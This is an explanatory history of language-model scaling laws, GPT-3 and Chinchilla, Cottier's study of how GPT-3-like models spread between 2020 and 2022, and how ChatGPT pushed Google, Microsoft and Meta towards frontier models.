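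## 2017–2022: How scaling laws made progress predictable

The 2013 race model takes each team's capability as given. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at Baidu, OpenAI and DeepMind published scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, training data and training compute. These formulas helped outsiders estimate what a budget would buy, and they supplied much of the information Bostrom had lacked in 2017.

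### Baidu's learning curves

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu wanted a more reliable way to improve AI than waiting for better designs. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), they wrote that new designs often depend on "unreliable epiphany", while a company has more control over how much data it collects and computing it buys.

The researchers took leading models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They divided each training set into pieces that roughly doubled in size, the largest hundreds of times bigger than the smallest. For each piece, they searched for the model size that made the fewest errors. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time.

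In all four fields the error followed a power law, ε = αm^β, where m is the amount of training data and β is a negative number. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Theorists had expected β to be −0.5 or −1, but the measured values were mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, so extra data helped less than they had predicted. Halving the loss, a standard measure of error, would take about seven times as much data for image recognition (β = −0.35) and about 36,000 times as much for models that predict the next word (β = −0.066).

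Better designs lowered the line without changing its slope, so a company with an ordinary design could expect about the same proportional gain from more data as a company with the best one. When the largest language models did worse than the line predicted, Hestness and colleagues usually closed much of the gap by adjusting the training settings. A newcomer could likewise use the line to find mistakes in its own work without seeing a rival's code.

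### OpenAI's power laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar experiments with transformers. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They also varied the models' shapes, which mattered surprisingly little. A wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

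The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large sample. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0, in units called nats.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted one formula for each resource that might be in short supply:

- **Parameters (N):** L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
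- **Tokens of data (D):** L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- **Training compute (C):** L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The unit of compute here is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations per second for one day. The compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. It assumes that the developer divides its budget well between model size and data.

Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 would fall to 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 5% to about 7%. A thousand times the compute cuts the loss by 29%, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

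Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any new compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger and train on only about twice as much data.

They also calculated where their formulas would have to fail. With data growing so slowly, the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. OpenAI's next large model used 3,640, so a cautious reader in early 2020 could have expected the gains to run out soon afterwards. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 later used about 24 times as much compute as the predicted breaking point. Developers were by then adding data faster, which makes the breaking point much higher.

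### What GPT-3 added

An 11% lower loss is hard to sell, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, May 2020) showed what lower loss could do for a user. The paper described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions, starting at 125 million parameters. The loss stayed close to the expected trend for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

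Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to do a new task usually had to retrain it on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from its prompt. The user typed an instruction and usually 10 to 100 worked examples, such as English words with their French translations, and the model continued the pattern without any change to its parameters.

With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 71.2% of the questions in a trivia test without looking anything up. The best earlier system, which had been trained for such questions and could search a collection of documents, scored 68.0%. People trying to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-3 did worse on questions that people had typed into Google, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for a much smaller model trained for the task, and no version could reliably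 spell words backwards.

The training data also included some test questions. By the time Brown and colleagues found the mistake, retraining would have cost too much. They estimated that the overlap had little effect on most scores.

Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop found it remarkable that these abilities came "merely from scaling", according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several expected much larger models to keep improving. These observations were more useful to an outsider than the loss curve alone, because they connected spending on compute to abilities a customer might want.

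### Chinchilla's correction

OpenAI's advice on how to divide a budget turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. They described the loss with a single formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text exactly. A/N^α is the penalty for too few parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for too little data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

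Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so C ≈ 6ND. With a fixed budget, a developer that makes its model 1% larger must use about 1% less data. That exchange stops helping when αA/N^α = βB/D^β, which gives the best division. The best model size then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)).

If α and β are equal, the optimal model size and amount of data both grow as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues got exponents of 0.46 for model size and 0.54 for data from this formula, and almost exactly 0.5 for each from two other methods. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a model about three times larger on about three times as much text.

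Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer partly because of how they handled the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it gradually until the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and treated the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. A run planned to be that short would have lowered the learning rate sooner and reached a lower loss. Most of their models were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

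DeepMind tested the new balance by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. The last column shows scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (operations) | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
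| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 67.6% |

The formula shows why Gopher did worse than Chinchilla. Gopher's penalty for limited size was about 0.05, but its penalty for limited data was 0.25. Chinchilla's penalties were 0.08 and 0.16, so its total was lower even though it had a quarter of the parameters.

This reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3. By the same formula, a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach GPT-3's loss with a third of its training compute. The saving may be smaller, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found that the published values fit DeepMind's own data poorly. The replication's values imply a model of about 40 billion parameters and three-fifths of GPT-3's training compute. Either model would also take much less compute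 to run than GPT-3, since the compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. But a rival would need several times as much training text as GPT-3 used.

OpenAI's mistake is also evidence that other developers were reading its papers. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that many large models after GPT-3 had been trained on about 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, in line with OpenAI's advice. These included Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Separate teams are less likely to make the same expensive error independently than to find the same good recipe.

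Few developers follow the Chinchilla balance exactly today, because it minimises only training compute. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, against six in training. A model therefore needs more compute for use than for training once it has handled more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. As *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains, developers now often train smaller models on more text than Chinchilla's rule recommends. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, against about 1.7 for GPT-3. Developers also use far more compute than in 2022 for post-training and for letting models reason before they answer, which these formulas do not cover.

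### From a curve to a budget request

A newcomer could use the 2020 compute formula to plan a large model before paying for it. Suppose a team trains four small models, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets the losses the formula predicts. By outside estimates, GPT-3 cost roughly $5 million to train, or about $1,400 per petaflop/s-day. The table uses that price throughout.

| Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Approximate cost |
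|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.35 (measured) | $14 |
| 0.1 | 2.98 (measured) | $140 |
| 1 | 2.66 (measured) | $1,400 |
| 10 | 2.37 (measured) | $14,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 (forecast) | $1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 1.68 (forecast) | $14 million |

The team fits a straight line to the logarithms of the first four results and extends it. After spending about $15,000 on computing, the team can tell its managers what loss to expect from a $1.4 million model. A real project also has to pay staff and do many more small runs to choose the model size and training settings. Still, the test runs can cost far less than the large model they are used to justify.

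DeepMind planned Chinchilla this way. In one of its three methods, it chose nine compute budgets and trained models of several sizes with each. For each budget, loss was lowest at an intermediate size. DeepMind extended the trend in those best sizes to Gopher's budget, 192 times the largest of the nine. The three methods suggested a model of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and DeepMind built one with 70 billion. OpenAI later reported that it had also forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs.

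A small error in the slope can be expensive. If the true exponent in the example were 0.045 instead of 0.050, the 1,000-unit model would have a loss of 1.93, only about 2% worse than forecast. But reaching the forecast loss of 1.88 would take about 1,670 units of compute, which would cost two-thirds more.

### What the curves could not predict

Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth changes in loss might hide sudden changes in what a model can do, and GPT-3's arithmetic soon provided an example. The version with 13 billion parameters answered fewer than 10% of three-digit additions correctly, while the full model answered 80%. By the 2020 formula for parameters, that increase in size should cut the loss by about 18%, but nobody could have worked out the jump in arithmetic from that figure. GPT-3's trivia scores rose smoothly with size, so some skills were easier to forecast than others.

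Outsiders tried to forecast skills directly. The blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* extrapolated the published test scores of GPT-3's eight versions to larger models, because the loss formulas could not predict those scores. Such forecasts could easily be too low. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4% by June 2023, but Chinchilla passed that score 15 months early.

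The curves also did not predict revenue. A company could estimate that spending another $12.6 million would lower its model's loss from 1.88 to 1.68, but it could not tell how much customers would pay for the improvement. In the summer of 2020, OpenAI had not yet begun charging for GPT-3. An executive who fully trusted the formula could therefore still have a sensible reason not to spend the money.

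### The dispute over the scaling hypothesis

In 2020 the main disagreement was about what further scaling would produce. The scaling hypothesis is the claim that simple neural networks will develop general intelligence if developers make them large enough and train them on enough varied data. Its best-known defence is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen.

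Gwern argued that the last small reductions in a model's loss might require most of what people call understanding. A model first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words tend to appear together. These easy lessons reduce the loss a great deal. Later ones matter more to a reader but have little effect on the average loss. Gwern gave the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" likes sweet things. Readers would notice the wrong pronoun, but always choosing the right one instead of guessing would lower a model's average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Reasoning about causes, or remembering which characters in a story are dead, affects the average even less.

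Gwern had once found this argument too neat, since learning such things might have taken more text than exists, or a completely different design. Gwern found GPT-3 more convincing because it used an old, simple design and its curve still had not flattened. Gwern extended OpenAI's curve and estimated that a thousand times more compute would reduce the loss from 1.73 to about 1.24, but did not claim to know what abilities that would bring.

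Gwern wrote in the essay that GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss of its predecessor, GPT-2, but mistakenly compared GPT-2's loss in bits with GPT-3's in nats. In nats, the loss fell 25%, from about 2.3 to 1.73. The correction slightly helps Gwern's case, since GPT-3 gained new abilities with a smaller fall in loss than the 28% forecast for the next thousandfold increase.

Many researchers doubted that text alone could be enough. In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued that people understand each other because they share experience of the physical and social world. They also noted that doubling the size of the best model had gained only 1.5 points on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and wrote that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted this and replied that GPT-3 had raised the record from 68%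 to 86%. More than half of that gain came from examples in the prompt, which showed the model that it should give exactly one word. Without them, GPT-3 scored 76%, still 8 points above the old record and a much larger gain than the 1.5 points Bisk and colleagues had cited.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made the best-known attack on GPT-3 itself. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) described a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another story, it wrote that a lawyer went to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned how words go together but almost nothing about the world. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague ran their tests, and they published all 157 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*.

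GPT-3 got the juice question right when Marcus and Davis reworded it as a multiple-choice problem, which could mean that the knowledge was there and needed the right prompt. But they argued that users couldn't know in advance which wording would work, which was a good reason not to rely on GPT-3 in 2020.

Their tests were weaker evidence about larger models. They wrote that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit", but GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and only about 14 times as much training text. They also tested only one size of GPT-3, while Brown and colleagues had compared eight and found that larger ones did much better on several tasks. Later models rarely made mistakes this simple, though this was partly due to post-training.

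A person could also expect the loss to keep falling and still doubt the conclusion. The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would produce text that sounded more like reasoning without becoming "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. The scaling laws could not settle the disagreement, because both sides could expect the same loss.

Gwern did not expect many organisations to act on the curves either. Google and DeepMind had the money, staff and computers, but in Gwern's view they did not share OpenAI's belief in scaling. Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an "arms race". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern recalled that the paper had met with "much scoffing". The original essay had included the question of whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build far larger systems, and in October 2025 an editor added the answer "Roughly, yes."

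## 2020–2022: Who built models like GPT-3 and what held others back

By September 2022 a dozen models comparable to GPT-3 had appeared, though Gwern had doubted that many organisations would follow it. The fullest account of who built them is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier finished for the think tank Rethink Priorities in December 2022. Cottier wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3, using published papers and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. His study is probably the best direct evidence on whether published results drew in other developers.

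*Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* defines a GPT-3-like model as one that predicts text, is dense (it uses all its parameters for every token), and took at least 10^23 operations to train, on roughly the right amount of data according to the scaling laws. Training GPT-3 took about three times that much compute. The threshold is a flawed measure of ability because developers can waste compute, but it excludes large models that were barely trained. One Chinese model had more parameters than GPT-3 but fell short of the threshold because its developers trained it on so little text.

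### The models that followed

Chinese and South Korean companies built several of the dozen models. The table lists the main models built elsewhere, except Chinchilla. It also includes GPT-NeoX-20B, which was too small to meet the definition.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup | 178 billion | August 2021 | Nobody outside |
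| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 | Nobody outside |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | 20 billion | February 2022 | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | 175 billion | May 2022 | Researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an open collaboration | 176 billion | July 2022 | Anyone |

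DeepMind was the first to surpass GPT-3. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, and kept the model secret for another year. OpenAI had also waited to publish its result. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, in which case DeepMind took about 14 months to surpass it.

Meta set out to copy GPT-3 as closely as it could, and released OPT-175B 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted this as the first successful replication because OPT-175B's average score on 14 tests was only about 2% below GPT-3's. But many people who used both models found OPT-175B much worse. In January 2023 Cottier added a note accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly weaker than GPT-3. An equally useful copy of GPT-3 therefore took longer than 23 months.

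Meta, EleutherAI and BigScience all said they wanted outside researchers to be able to study large models directly. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI had kept their weights private, partly because they feared misuse. *Publication decisions for large language models* describes the three open projects as a reaction to that secrecy. OpenAI's paper had shown that such a model was possible, and the company's refusal to share it gave these groups a reason to build their own.

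No university, volunteer group or government laboratory seems to have built a GPT-3-like model alone. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a company with an AI research team and more than $10 million, or from a partnership that included such a company. BLOOM came from such a partnership. Hugging Face, an AI company that had raised at least $40 million, led much of the work, and French research agencies gave computing time worth about $3.4 million.

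### What a copy cost

| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including tests and failed runs | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are Cottier's estimates. The range for GPT-3's final run is $5 million to $33 million, so the often-quoted $5 million is at the bottom of it.

Most of the sevenfold fall came from better chips and better use of them. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which can do 125 trillion operations a second. Meta used the newer A100, which can do 312 trillion and cost about the same to rent. By the reported figures, OpenAI got 21% of its chips' top speed and Meta got 47%. Each chip therefore did about 26 trillion useful operations a second for OpenAI and 147 trillion for Meta, 5.6 times as many. The remaining difference is well within the error of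 the cost estimates.

Public code probably helped Meta use its chips so well. Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, software for splitting a large model across many chips, and in 2021 its developers published advice on using it with thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience built on this code. *Publication decisions for large language models* points out that Nvidia had a commercial reason to give the code away, because it encouraged people to train models on Nvidia's hardware.

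Chinchilla's better training recipe came out in March 2022, too late for OPT-175B. Using DeepMind's published formula, Cottier estimated that the final training run for a later copy of GPT-3 would cost about $300,000 for a developer with its own chips and just under $1 million for one renting them at full price. The formula's corrected values would raise both estimates by roughly three-quarters.

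Cottier also worked out how much money a team could save by being experienced. The total compute bill for copying GPT-3 on A100 chips is roughly

$816,000 × K × D / U

The $816,000 is the full rental price of the chip time GPT-3's training run would need if every chip always worked at top speed. U is the share of top speed that the team achieves. K is the team's total compute divided by the compute in its final run, so failed attempts raise it. D is the fraction of the full rental price that the team pays.

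| | Leading lab | Capable newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of top speed (U) | 50% | 30% |
| Total compute ÷ final run (K) | 2 | 5 |
| Share of full price paid (D) | 30% | 63% |
| Total compute bill | $1.0 million | $8.6 million |

The newcomer here is a team of about four people with two years of experience between them. Cottier's headline figures are somewhat higher, at about $2 million for one of the top three to seven labs and $10 million for the newcomer. By this crude formula, a company without the best engineers could still copy GPT-3 if it paid several times as much.

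### Compute and expertise as obstacles

Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by expertise. On average, a project's compute cost about 16 times as much as its staff, though the plausible range is 3 to 81 times. Data cost even less than staff, and OpenAI had published most of the necessary ideas.

EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group that ran short of compute. According to *EleutherAI* (2022), the group's own account, it began work in July 2020 on a public copy of GPT-3. Most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They first used chips that Google lent free to researchers, but these were not enough. CoreWeave, which was just starting to rent out AI chips, then gave them free use of its hardware in return for testing it. The volunteers spent none of their own money on compute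 for GPT-NeoX-20B, but the model had only a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and performed much worse.

Sid Black, who did the most work on GPT-NeoX-20B, thought there was a 40–50% chance that the team had enough skill to replicate GPT-3 and lacked only the chips. Cottier thought this was too optimistic because a larger training run would have caused problems the team had never faced.

The group also lost time because OpenAI had not released its code or data. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that public training code would have saved EleutherAI about two months, and Meta, with its larger and more experienced staff, only two weeks. The lack of a large public dataset delayed EleutherAI by roughly another month. It had to build its own, the Pile, which it published and Meta later used as part of the training data for OPT-175B. Cottier calls this accumulation a diffusion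 cascade, in which each group that publishes code, data or advice makes the next attempt easier, even if the original developer never releases its model.

The cost figures probably understate the importance of expertise, because they include salaries but not the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Cottier guessed that at least thousands of companies, and most states, could have paid for the compute. Only about a dozen organisations or partnerships built a GPT-3-like model, so most of those that could afford one either could not assemble a team or never tried.

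### Why Google and DeepMind were not first

Like Gwern, Cottier thinks that Google and DeepMind had the means to build GPT-3 first, but had not yet realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably language models improved with scale. They learned both from GPT-3 and then built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM, probably without needing anything else that OpenAI had published.

In Latent Space's 2024 interview *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and then large-model work at Google, instead blames how Google allocated its chips. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, was already talking about trillion-parameter models at Google in 2017. But Google gave its researchers credits to spend on chips, and anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. While OpenAI was training GPT-3, Luan woke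 up every day worried that Shazeer would get there first. Luan thinks Google would have won easily if it had given Shazeer half its chips.

The two explanations fit together if Cottier's claim is about Google as an organisation. At least one of its researchers believed in scaling, but its managers didn't believe in it strongly enough to take chips away from everyone else until GPT-3 gave them a reason to. Cottier estimates that Google still took about 18 months to pass GPT-3, more than twice as long as DeepMind.

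DeepMind was further along than outsiders could tell. *The Scaling Hypothesis* attributed its lack of a model like GPT-3 to its research philosophy, which was to copy the abilities of a mammal's brain one at a time and look for the right algorithm for each. About three months after GPT-3 appeared, Gwern challenged readers to name one new dense model at least a tenth of its size. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that his group began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 gave the organisation an extra push. DeepMind therefore learned about scaling partly by hiring someone from OpenAI before the scaling laws or GPT-3 were published.

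### How much difference publication made

Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor in speeding up the followers, ahead of donated compute and public software. Most of this publicity came from demonstrations. OpenAI released the paper on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July, when early users of OpenAI's online service began posting examples on Twitter, including working computer code. The scaling curves had been public since January, so many people seem to have taken an interest only after they saw what a large model could do.

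The timing supports the idea that GPT-3 caused much of what followed. GPT-3 and OPT-175B each took about three months from project start to finished model, yet nobody else announced a comparable model until May 2021, a year after OpenAI's paper. If other companies had been independently working towards the same result, one of them would probably have announced it sooner. Many followers also copied GPT-3's training recipe, including its mistake about how much data to use.

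Cottier estimated that without the paper, another developer would have discovered GPT-3's abilities, or the scaling laws behind them, about six months later, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. This is little more than an informed guess. Cottier started with three estimates of how far GPT-3 was ahead of expectations. Two readings of past trends in training compute gave 25 months and 2 months, and a researcher's remark suggested 12. Cottier lowered their weighted average of 11 months to six, partly because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising.

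If the six-month estimate is right, publication sped up the field but was not necessary for it to become crowded. This applies best to Google and DeepMind, which could have found the result themselves. Smaller developers depended on someone publishing it. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, and if DeepMind had been first, AI21 Labs, Meta and EleutherAI might have waited much longer to learn that scaling worked. OpenAI's openness probably sped them up by more than six months.

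Many of the study's figures could also be wrong by a factor of several, and Cottier describes the database behind them as incomplete and not always based on the most reliable sources. Nine cases from one branch of AI are a small basis for generalising, and they exclude secret models. The study also covers only models that were built, so a company that read the GPT-3 paper and decided not to compete would not appear. The case studies are therefore better evidence of why some developers entered than of how often the paper persuaded readers to compete.

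### The people who left to start companies

Researchers from OpenAI, Google and DeepMind also founded new companies to build large models. The table gives each company's first large announced funding round.

| Company | Founded | Founders included | First large round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 2019 | Aidan Gomez, co-inventor of the transformer at Google | $40 million, September 2021 |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario Amodei, head of research at OpenAI | $124 million, May 2021 |
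| Character.AI | 2021 | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas of Google | $150 million, March 2023 |
| Adept | 2022 | David Luan; Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, co-inventors of the transformer | $65 million, April 2022 |
| Inflection | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan of DeepMind | $225 million, May 2022 |

Four of the five companies raised their money before ChatGPT came out, so investors were already willing to fund large models when nobody had a hit product. Even the smallest round, Cohere's, was four times what Cottier thought an inexperienced team would need to replicate GPT-3.

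These founders needed the published papers much less than Meta or EleutherAI did. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on OpenAI's scaling laws, and Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, who led the GPT-3 paper, all co-founded Anthropic. Simonyan had worked on Gopher and Chinchilla, as had Erich Elsen, who co-founded Adept. Luan says that much of what matters in training the largest models is never published and that people learn it only by doing the work. A startup that hired from the right team could get this knowledge at once, which removed Cottier's second obstacle and made it easier to raise money to overcome the first.

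The startups are therefore weaker evidence that published results drew in new developers. Cohere was founded before the 2020 scaling laws appeared, and Anthropic's founders knew the results before they were published. The papers may still have helped convince investors, but in 2021 money was cheap and the founders had impressive records. Adept and Inflection raised their first rounds just after American interest rates began to rise, so cheap money explains their funding less well. By March 2024 Adept had raised $420 million, but within months Adept, Inflection and Character.AI had all lost their leaders to much larger companies.

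## 2022–2026: How ChatGPT turned the largest technology companies towards frontier models

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the surprise was how many people wanted to use it. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) reported more than a million users within days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Researchers learned little about scaling from the release, because the chatbot ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and OpenAI had published most of the post-training method months earlier.

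ChatGPT's revenue came later than its users, so companies that reacted in early 2023 had seen enormous demand but very little proof that it would pay. OpenAI started selling a $20-a-month subscription in February 2023. A few weeks earlier, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had not yet worked out its business model, even though a planned share sale valued it at $29 billion. By December 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users and OpenAI expected it to bring in nearly $10 billion that year, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

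The table separates what each large company had built or funded before ChatGPT from what it did next.

| Company | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla | Merged its two AI labs (April 2023); released Gemini (December 2023); bought stakes in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | $3 billion for OpenAI; Megatron-Turing, with Nvidia | Announced $10 billion more for OpenAI (January 2023); later built its own models |
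| Meta | OPT-175B; a very large order of AI chips | Formed a product group for generative AI; released Llama 2 for commercial use (July 2023) |
| Amazon | A 20-billion-parameter model from its Alexa team | Committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic (September 2023); released Ergo (December 2026) |
| xAI | Did not exist | Founded in March 2023; released its first Grok model that November |

The early models cost very little by these companies' standards. Cottier estimates that all the computing behind OPT-175B cost $6 million, about one five-thousandth of Meta's capital spending in 2022. A company that size could act on the scaling results without risking much, so a large model from before ChatGPT is stronger evidence that a company was interested in scaling than that it was committed to it.

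### Google's alarm

Google had the most to lose from ChatGPT because digital advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and users who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advert. In December 2022, Grant and Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Google's management had declared a "code red".

Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that could rival ChatGPT. But such systems made things up and sometimes produced hateful text, and a startup could survive complaints about this more easily than Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that without OpenAI's release, Google would have "probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line".

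Pichai moved people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to work on new AI products, aiming for a conference in May 2023. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described an order to add generative AI within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users.

On 20 April 2023 Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind, the London lab it had bought in 2014. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that one focused team with Google's computing resources behind it would make faster progress. The team's first big project would be a series of models that handled images and other media as well as text. The merger also addressed the competition for chips among Google's researchers that David Luan had described.

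Google's first results were poor. It released the first Gemini model in December 2023, and its AI search summaries later became notorious for advising people to eat glue and rocks. But in November 2025 Gemini 3 did so well that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared his own "code red" and postponed OpenAI's advertising plans.

Before ChatGPT appeared, Google's researchers had trained PaLM in response to GPT-3 and the scaling results. ChatGPT then changed what the company released, how it organised its labs and how many people worked on frontier models.

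### Microsoft's bet on OpenAI

Microsoft invested in large models years before ChatGPT, initially because of Google. In 2018, Microsoft had doubts about OpenAI. According to TechCentral.ie, chief executive Satya Nadella couldn't tell how OpenAI's research would help Microsoft, while chief technology officer Kevin Scott worried that a refusal might send OpenAI to Amazon "in a huff".

By June 2019 Scott was much more worried about Google. Scott (2019) wrote in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Bill Gates later used as court evidence, that Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own copy of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Google had published the design, but Microsoft's computing systems weren't good enough to train it quickly. Google was already putting BERT into its products, and one measure of how well Google Search answered questions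 had just risen by 10 percentage points. Scott judged Microsoft to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning.

Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief as a good explanation of why he wanted to go ahead. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that year, and Quartz (2026) reports that it invested another $2 billion in 2021. OpenAI did not publish its scaling laws until January 2020, so they can't explain the first investment. Scott had instead seen a competitor use its larger models to improve its products.

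Microsoft was preparing its $10 billion investment in OpenAI months before ChatGPT's release, though the investment looks like a reaction to ChatGPT because Microsoft announced it on 23 January 2023, less than two months after the release. GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI dates the preparations to April 2022. Nadella wrote in an email that month that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer around Microsoft's operating system in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the better business. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relayed news of the negotiations.

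Microsoft had some evidence of demand by then. It had held an exclusive licence to GPT-3 since 2020, and in June 2022 its subsidiary GitHub began charging programmers for Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model. ChatGPT may have made the final approval easier. In January 2023 Microsoft's board received a memo projecting a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero.

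At first, the deal did not add another developer at the frontier. Nadella said that Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so it diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams. He called the result "a massive dependency on OpenAI". Microsoft had loosened that dependency by May 2026, exchanging its exclusive licence for a non-exclusive one lasting until 2032 and launching three AI models of its own, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*. It was still not among the four companies that Stanford HAI found at the top that spring.

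### Meta's chips and open weights

Before ChatGPT, Meta already had a research lab, a copy of GPT-3 and a large supply of chips, but it had bought most of the chips with content recommendation in mind. In Dwarkesh Patel's April 2024 podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg*, Meta's chief executive said the company had run short of computing power while trying to catch up with TikTok. Its short-video service, Reels, had started recommending posts from strangers, so it had to choose among hundreds of millions of posts instead of thousands. Zuckerberg ordered enough chips for Reels, then doubled the order in case Meta needed them for something else. He expected that to involve training large models, but probably for recommending content.

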